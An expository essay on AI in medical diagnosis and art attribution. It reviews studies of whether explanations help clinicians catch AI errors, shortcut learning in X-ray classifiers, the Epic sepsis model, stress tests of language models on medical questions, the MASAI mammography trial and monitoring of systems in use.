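A doctor uses a system well by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film shows pneumonia, the doctor's accuracy is:

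$$\text{accuracy} = a f + (1-a)\,o$$

Here *a* is the system's accuracy, *f* is the share of its right answers that the doctor follows, and *o* is the share of its wrong answers that the doctor overrules.

Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 films. A doctor who sees only the scores follows 70% of the right answers and overrules 60% of the wrong ones, and so gets 56 + 12 = 68 films right. A persuasive explanation might make the doctor follow 90% of all answers, right or wrong. An informative one might make the doctor follow 80% of the right answers and overrule 80% of the wrong ones:

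| | Classifier right (80 films) | Classifier wrong (20 films) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows | Correct decision: 72 persuasive, 64 informative | Mistake: 18 persuasive, 4 informative |
| Doctor overrules | Mistake: 8 persuasive, 16 informative | Correct decision: 2 persuasive, 16 informative |

The doctor makes 80 correct decisions with the informative explanation and 74 with the persuasive one. The persuasive explanation still looks better if trust is the measure, because the doctor accepts 90 answers with it and only 68 with the informative one. Of those 90 answers, 18 are wrong, and accepting them is an example of automation bias.

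The doctor still makes more correct decisions with the persuasive explanation than with the score alone, because the classifier is usually right. If the classifier were right only half the time, the same explanation would reduce the doctor's correct decisions from 65 to 50. Explanations can therefore raise accuracy in an experiment even though doctors catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

Trust is also easy to raise. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted recommendations about as much with empty explanations, which gave no insight into the recommendation, as with real ones. An example of an empty explanation would be "We suggest this because our algorithm calculated it". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding that citations in chatbot answers raised people's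 trust even when the citations were random. Neither experiment was about medical diagnosis, but *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) found that a language model's explanations made three doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, which is an improvement only if those diagnoses were right.

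Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the system's errors. Two found that explanations did, two found that they made things worse, and two found no effect or a mixed one. Thirty-three of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% of all 51 as having a high risk of bias.

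The review also lists 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, which is probably an overcount. One of them tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% when saliency maps were added. Nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions, and the further gain with saliency maps was not statistically significant.

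### Heatmaps and the system's mistakes

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest benefit for doctors. In the study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. Everyone saw the same AI score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions found and the share of clear X-rays correctly identified, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap.

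Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% of the clear films to about 23%. This is a benefit because a false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan.

Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. The two groups of experts used the heatmaps differently:

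| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: right answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: right answers followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong answers overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on both measures. The radiologists followed the system more often when it was right, but overruled it slightly less often when it was wrong. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about only five of the 50 films, so the drop in overruling could be due to chance. But there is no sign that heatmaps helped the radiologists catch errors. Hatherley and colleagues cite the radiology experiment as evidence that heatmaps did help, but the general conclusion they quote is true only of the factory workers.

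Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the protective effect directly by giving clinicians deliberately biased models. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

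Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if they saw heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. This last difference, about two points, was not statistically significant, and even if it was real, most of the loss in accuracy remained.

The problem was visible in these explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician has to recognise that the highlighted area shows bone density, realise that this is irrelevant, and discard the prediction. Some clinicians may notice the oddity and still defer to the model. Lack and colleagues describe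 a study of paediatric care in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

Experiments like these also use invented or old cases, and heatmaps may influence doctors less in clinical practice. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in an emergency department where 45 doctors received predictions and heatmaps while treating patients. The model was highly accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

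### Explanations in words

A written explanation is easier to follow than a heatmap, so it is more useful when the system is right and more dangerous when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 623 people who had no medical training. Each participant judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. A classifier gave an answer for each photograph, ten of them right and two wrong. Some participants saw only the answer and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a heatmap, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

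| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the classifier was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written reasons had the best overall figure, though the overall differences between the four formats were not statistically significant. When the classifier was wrong, written reasons did statistically significantly more harm than the bare answer. At these rates, written reasons would do worse than the bare answer if the classifier were right less than about 58% of the time.

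GPT-4V generated explanations for diagnoses that the classifier had already made, which makes it very similar to the rhetorician who defends every decision a doctor makes, good or bad. Its explanations rarely included made-up signs of disease. In one case, the classifier mislabelled an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so the explanation sounds convincing to someone who does not know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

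Xu and colleagues set 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, the doctors' first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing written reasons raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the doctors did best with no explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

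Wrong AI predictions barely lowered the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but a simpler explanation is that their accuracy was already low and could not fall much further. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often, which is better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong predictions. But Xu and colleagues count participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and this would include someone who ignored the AI but did not know the disease.

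Radiologists seem to benefit from reading a language model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given little or no explanation.

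Compared with seeing the bare diagnosis, reading GPT-4's reasoning mostly made radiologists more willing to accept right diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures do not support this in the same comparison. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they read the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not, so radiologists who read the reasoning had slightly better advice. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, reasoning had no significant effect, although a statistical model that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

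The list of five diagnoses did worst. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but a ready-made list may make them stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on it.

### The argument that reasoning text invites deference

Lack and colleagues think designers should stop offering a model's reasoning to users as an explanation. Their argument draws on other people's experiments, and they did not run one themselves.

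A chain of thought looks like human deliberation, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which encourages readers to see the system as something that thinks. This alone does not make people defer to it, since they would not trust every thinking person to calculate a drug dose. But many people also believe that computers are objective and that AI is cleverer than they are. Someone who combines these beliefs with the impression that the system thinks may treat it as an authority, letting its conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence when it should only add to it. They may then trust it with untested tasks. For example, they may assume that a model that detects pneumonia well is good at diagnosis in general.

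Lack and colleagues argue that faithful reasoning would not solve this, because an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer can still persuade the reader. They add that existing evidence shows that explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, citing a study of doctors choosing antidepressants.

The results for laypeople in the skin cancer experiment fit this argument well, but those for radiologists fit it less well, because step-by-step reasoning did not make them noticeably more likely than the bare answer to accept a wrong diagnosis. Explanations also don't always increase deference to errors, as the Siemens workers showed. Lack and colleagues accept that deference depends on the user and the task, so their advice to discourage user-facing reasoning altogether seems too broad. The advice is more convincing for patients. When Afolabi and colleagues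 had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three language models' answers to medical questions, the physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

### Why some explanations helped

Unlike the clinicians, the factory workers saw a picture of a faultless circuit board next to each one they inspected, so they could compare the two wherever the heatmap marked a spot and see whether a component was missing. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with laypeople recruited online, heatmaps improved the laypeople's balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. People apparently need little expertise to use an explanation if they can see the system's mistake in the picture. Clinicians have no faultless version of a patient's own lungs for comparison, and they cannot see from an X-ray that bone density is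 irrelevant.

When a mistake is not obvious, clinicians have to rely on medical knowledge instead of a reference picture to notice it. But experts may gain less from AI advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found a benefit for doctors who were not radiologists, while the radiologists were already so accurate on most cases that advice could hardly improve their results.

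The content of the explanation probably matters as well. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested a system designed to explain its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. The 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with these explanations than with the predictions alone, and the improvement had no clear relation to their experience. Ud Din and colleagues likewise found that explanations using medical concepts or similar cases improved decisions in several studies, whereas heatmaps more reliably improved clinicians' opinion of the system. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, however, adding detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate.

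Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their experiments. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the AI's advice was correct, so participants could only gain by agreeing. Explanations that persuade clinicians to follow an AI also tend to improve decisions when it is right nine times out of ten, but would make them worse when the AI is biased, as the models in Jabbour and colleagues' study were.

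Whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may also matter. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's answer first. Among the primary care doctors who read written reasons, this raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points, although final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. A hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before the system shows its own. The two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a protective effect also tried to prevent easy agreement. One deliberately added obstacles to accepting the advice, and the other gave clinicians contrasting arguments, as opposing lawyers would in court.

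## Whether testing can show that a diagnostic system is robust and safe

Clinicians often miss a diagnostic system's mistakes even when they see an explanation, so patients depend heavily on the tests it passed before use. But these tests can only establish an upper bound on the failure rate for cases like those tested, and several medical systems have scored well while relying on features unrelated to disease.

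### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a classifier reads 300 X-rays without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a classifier that fails occasionally can get through 300 films by luck. If it fails on a share *p* of all films, its chance of getting *n* independent films right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

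$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a system has no failures on 300 films, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and the limit drops to 0.1% at the same confidence if it has none on 3,000. One failure in the 300 films raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Only films from patients who have pneumonia can show how often a classifier misses it, and such patients may be rare. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), only 39 of the 3,807 test films from Indiana showed pneumonia. Even a classifier that caught all 39 could still miss about 7% of future cases.

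The films must also be independent, which ten films of one patient are not. The developer must choose the system before the test. If 20 companies each test a classifier that fails 1% of the time, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 films without a failure, and that company will probably advertise the result.

The hardest condition to meet is that the test films be of the same kind as those the classifier will read in use. Three thousand perfect readings at one hospital do not establish an upper limit on the failure rate at another with different scanners and sicker patients, or on the failure rate when someone deliberately alters the input. An attacker looks for rare changes that cause mistakes, and a test set of ordinary cases may not include them. Developers can test against known kinds of alteration, but passing shows resistance only to those kinds. Making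 the classifier more resistant can also reduce its accuracy on unaltered films.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two original hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of all the films with pneumonia but only about 20% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai film as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH film, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital's films separately, where this ranking is useless,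 its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

A network that the researchers trained to tell where a film came from was right on more than 99.9% of the films from these two hospitals. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of the picture, and its style differs between hospitals. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH film were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

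To check whether the pneumonia networks exploited this, the researchers put together training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They varied how common pneumonia was at each one and kept the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both hospitals | AUC on films from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

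As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the ordinary test score rose and performance in Indiana fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they depend on 39 patients with pneumonia, but the difference between the first and last rows is large. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test scores in the middle column would have chosen the network that performed worst in Indiana.

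Testing at another hospital exposed this shortcut but would not expose every one. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A network that relied on tubes could do well in tests at every hospital and still miss patients who had not yet been treated. The asthma rule in the pneumonia records had the same weakness.

A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took films of infected patients from one collection and films of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach with 408 positive films, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even the lettering on the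 films, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. One of the researchers explains in the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers discover medical AI models rely on shortcuts* (2021) that a system trained this way can learn to recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Taking both the positive and the negative training films from the Valencia region did not help either, since those networks also did well on their own test films and badly on others. The remaining performance was also suspect, because networks can identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and could use either as a clue wherever it was associated with infection. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19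 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

Researchers have since tried to find such problems in the data before anyone relies on a classifier. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that a film's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment, can also act as shortcuts. They trained separate models to detect shortcuts in a dataset.

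### The sepsis alert that missed most patients

The X-ray networks were experiments, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outsiders first examined it closely. The model, made by the electronic health records company Epic, recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

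The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The reliability of a validation study therefore depends on how it defines a correct answer. Results also depend on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

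This failure had little to do with complexity. The first version was a logistic regression, which is a readable model, but Epic kept it secret. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The second version, released in 2022, is a black box that uses gradient boosting, and Epic adjusts it to each hospital's past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new one was better at all four:

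| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with 60% of cases caught | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Epic changed the inputs and added the local adjustment at the same time, so the improvement does not show that the black-box design was responsible.

The model's performance still depends heavily on the hospital. Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model would have caught about 42% of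 all sepsis cases there.

Hospitals have been slow to act on this evidence. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Stress tests of language models

Language models do very well on medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's medical licensing exam. Researchers can stress-test a model by changing the questions to see whether such scores depend on something other than medical knowledge.

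Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from a standard American exam set and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. All six models tested did worse on the altered questions, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, fell from 63 right answers to 57, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29.

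Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models had been matching familiar patterns. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new questions are also harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every other option, whereas in the original it only had to recognise the best one. Doctors might also do worse on the new questions, but the study did not test any. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* compared models with physicians on cases designed to tempt the reader into a habitual answer. The models did much worse than the physicians and were overconfident.

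Models can answer many questions with images without seeing the image, which is a more basic problem. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, and GPT-5's score fell only from 80.9% to 67.6%. They then picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without it, when guessing among the five options would give 20%. Its score dropped to 20% once the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The familiar set of options had therefore helped it, or the questions were in its training data. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer without the image, which the benchmark counts as failure even though a hospital would want that response.

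In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers call this a "brittle reliance" on learned links between images and answers, which is too harsh. A model that ignored the new image and repeated its old answer would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the image in at least half of the questions. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read, as they acknowledge. Newer models generally did better than older ones under these stricter conditions.

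*Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that a model ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-rays. Leading models also wrote detailed descriptions of images they had not been given, including signs of disease. A simple check is to remove the images. If a model's score barely changes, the benchmark cannot show that the model reads X-rays. Researchers can also keep writing new questions, so that models cannot have memorised them. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) developed a medical exam that researchers can regenerate for this purpose.

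The strongest current models still make mistakes on simple visual tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 everyday questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers estimated that these five would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in total, 86% of the time on average.

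The drop is much smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 tries at a question right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its mistakes must therefore cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. A doctor who got a wrong answer from such a model and asked again would usually get the same wrong answer. Asking a different model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant of one spatial puzzle.

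None of these questions is medical, and Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the figures do not estimate how often a model would be wrong in a clinic. A single person answered the first question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models, and nobody tested whether people could give 16 right answers. But the kind of mistake matters for diagnosis, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading the picture, often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 points on visual ones.

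### A randomised trial of breast screening

Randomised trials give a hospital more relevant evidence than retrospective tests on old cases, because they measure what happens to patients when staff use the system. The strongest positive evidence of this kind comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial, 105,934 women were randomly assigned to this arrangement or to AI-supported reading. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial system scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer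 Rate*.

The main question was whether more cancers would slip through. Researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

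| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit. The result therefore shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse on this measure. A 12% difference could easily arise by chance, so the result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers by that amount, as AusDoc reported. The trial included more than 100,000 women, but there were only about 175 interval cancers to compare.

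The evidence for other benefits is stronger. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 versus 262), but that there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up is needed to tell these apart.

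The trial achieved these results without anyone having to explain the system's scores, which supports the case for relying on tested performance. But it tested one system in one country's screening programme, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it gives no evidence about what would happen if the AI worked alone. Such trials are also rare. When the final results came out, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. The study of Epic's new sepsis model, by comparison, did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

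### Monitoring a system in use

A system that passed its tests can perform worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend that developers first test a model on more recent patients than those in its training data and on patients from another institution. They also want developers to record each input, prediction and actual outcome so that the hospital can monitor accuracy and notice when new data start to differ from the training data. Jaltotage and Dwivedi (2024), in *Essentials for AI Research in Cardiology*, suggest setting dates in advance for deciding whether a system needs an update.

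Monitoring accuracy is slow when the disease is rare. Suppose a software update on the scanner doubles the share of pneumonia cases that a classifier misses, from 5% to 10%. A hospital would need about 150 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test. If the hospital takes 100 films a day and 1% of them show pneumonia, collecting those cases would take five months. Changes in the films or in the classifier's output are much quicker to detect. A sudden shift in the average brightness of the films, or in the share of patients the classifier flags, would show up within days. Staff would then have a reason to check the classifier's accuracy, though the shift alone would not prove that it had fallen.

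The hospital also has to find out the correct diagnoses. If the classifier and the radiologist both miss a case of pneumonia, the hospital may never learn of it unless the patient comes back. Having specialists reread a random sample of the films marked clear would catch some of these cases.

Sepsis alerts can change which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ failure and doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised does not count as a missed case. The recorded sepsis rate did not change after the four health systems switched to the new version, so the alerts' effect on the records was probably small there. A hospital can avoid this effect by first running a model silently,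 without showing its alerts to staff. Wong and colleagues could not do this for both versions at once because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

### What explanations added

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals, but their own investigation supports a more limited role for it. The poor results in Valencia first revealed a problem. Saliency maps then suggested possible causes, since they often highlighted the corner markers, the edges of the film and the shoulders. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative films look positive. These networks made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers.

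The maps and generated films did not prove that the classifiers used the markers, so the researchers tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when a film received a marker typical of positive films and fell when it received one typical of negative films. These changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. The explanations were useful because they helped the researchers decide which experiment to run.

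In Zech and colleagues' study, heatmaps drew attention to the metal markers but did not reveal differences that affected the whole picture. A network could tell films from the emergency department and the wards apart with 100% accuracy, and patients on the wards had pneumonia more often. The researchers had to look through the films themselves to notice that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Heatmaps are poor at showing such differences, just as LIME is with sepia photographs.

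This work required researchers with many films and time to experiment. A radiologist who sees a red patch over one marker cannot swap the marker and rerun the classifier before the next patient. Checking the first Epic model would not have required a special method. If Epic had published the weights, a hospital could have seen how much the score depended on antibiotic orders and asked whether the alert mostly repeated what the doctor already suspected.

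## Attributing paintings when the true answer cannot be looked up

Doctors who doubt a classifier's reading of an X-ray can often check it by ordering a CT scan, examining a tissue sample or waiting to see how the patient does. Nobody can check the attribution of a painting from 1505 in these ways, because the painter is dead and the surviving records may not mention the work. Developers therefore test attribution models against the opinions of art historians, which are sometimes wrong.

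### How an attribution model is built

The Swiss company Art Recognition has built models for more than 200 artists since 2019, using a process Holland describes in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*. Staff collect photographs of works that experts accept as the artist's, then a second set of similar-looking works by other people, such as pupils, followers and forgers. The second set can also include AI-generated pictures in the artist's style. The company balances the subjects in the two sets, because if only the genuine works included portraits, the model might learn to recognise portraits instead of the artist. It then adds rotated, flipped and differently lit versions of each picture and cuts the pictures into patches. Training takes up to a week.

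In *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution*, Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025) give more detail about a similar model, which they built for another company, Art Discovery. They used 85 paintings by Rubens and 56 by other artists, including van Dyck and Jordaens, who both worked with him. They cut photographs of the paintings into 12,385 square tiles, each covering about ten centimetres of canvas. Five separately trained networks score every tile, and the average is the painting's score. A painting counts as a Rubens if it scores above 0.608, a threshold the researchers chose using 14 paintings set aside for tuning.

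The model was right about 85% of the time on 14 further paintings. That fits 12 correct answers, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 98%. The thousands of tiles do not make the estimate more precise, because tiles from one painting share the same maker, photograph and varnish.

Afifi and colleagues then looked at individual paintings. *Samson and Delilah*, in London's National Gallery, scored 0.655, just enough to count as a Rubens. In 2021, Art Recognition had calculated a 91% chance that Rubens did not paint it. *Head of a Young Man* scored only 0.431, and none of its tiles passed the threshold. Afifi and colleagues still consider it genuine and think it scored low because the training set contained few close-up studies of heads. They may well be right, but they accept the model's result when it agrees with them and treat it as an error when it doesn't, so both results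 are weak tests of the attributions.

### The de Brécy Tondo

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child that closely resembles part of Raphael's *Sistine Madonna* in Dresden. In early 2023, researchers from Bradford and Nottingham used a facial recognition network to compare the faces in the two paintings and found a 95% similarity. According to Artnet News, one of the researchers, Hassan Ugail, said that this and earlier research showed the paintings were "undoubtedly" by the same artist. Art Recognition then ran its own model, which gave an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint the Tondo.

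The press treated this as a contradiction, but the two systems had measured different things:

| | Bradford's face comparison | Art Recognition's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Millions of faces | Over 100 images, plus imitations and other works that are not by Raphael |
| What it compares | The faces in two pictures | The brushwork, colour and composition of one picture with those of both training groups |
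| What the number means | How alike the faces are | How strongly the picture resembles the genuine group rather than the other group |
| Likely result for a good copy of the *Sistine Madonna* | A high score | A low score, if the model works |

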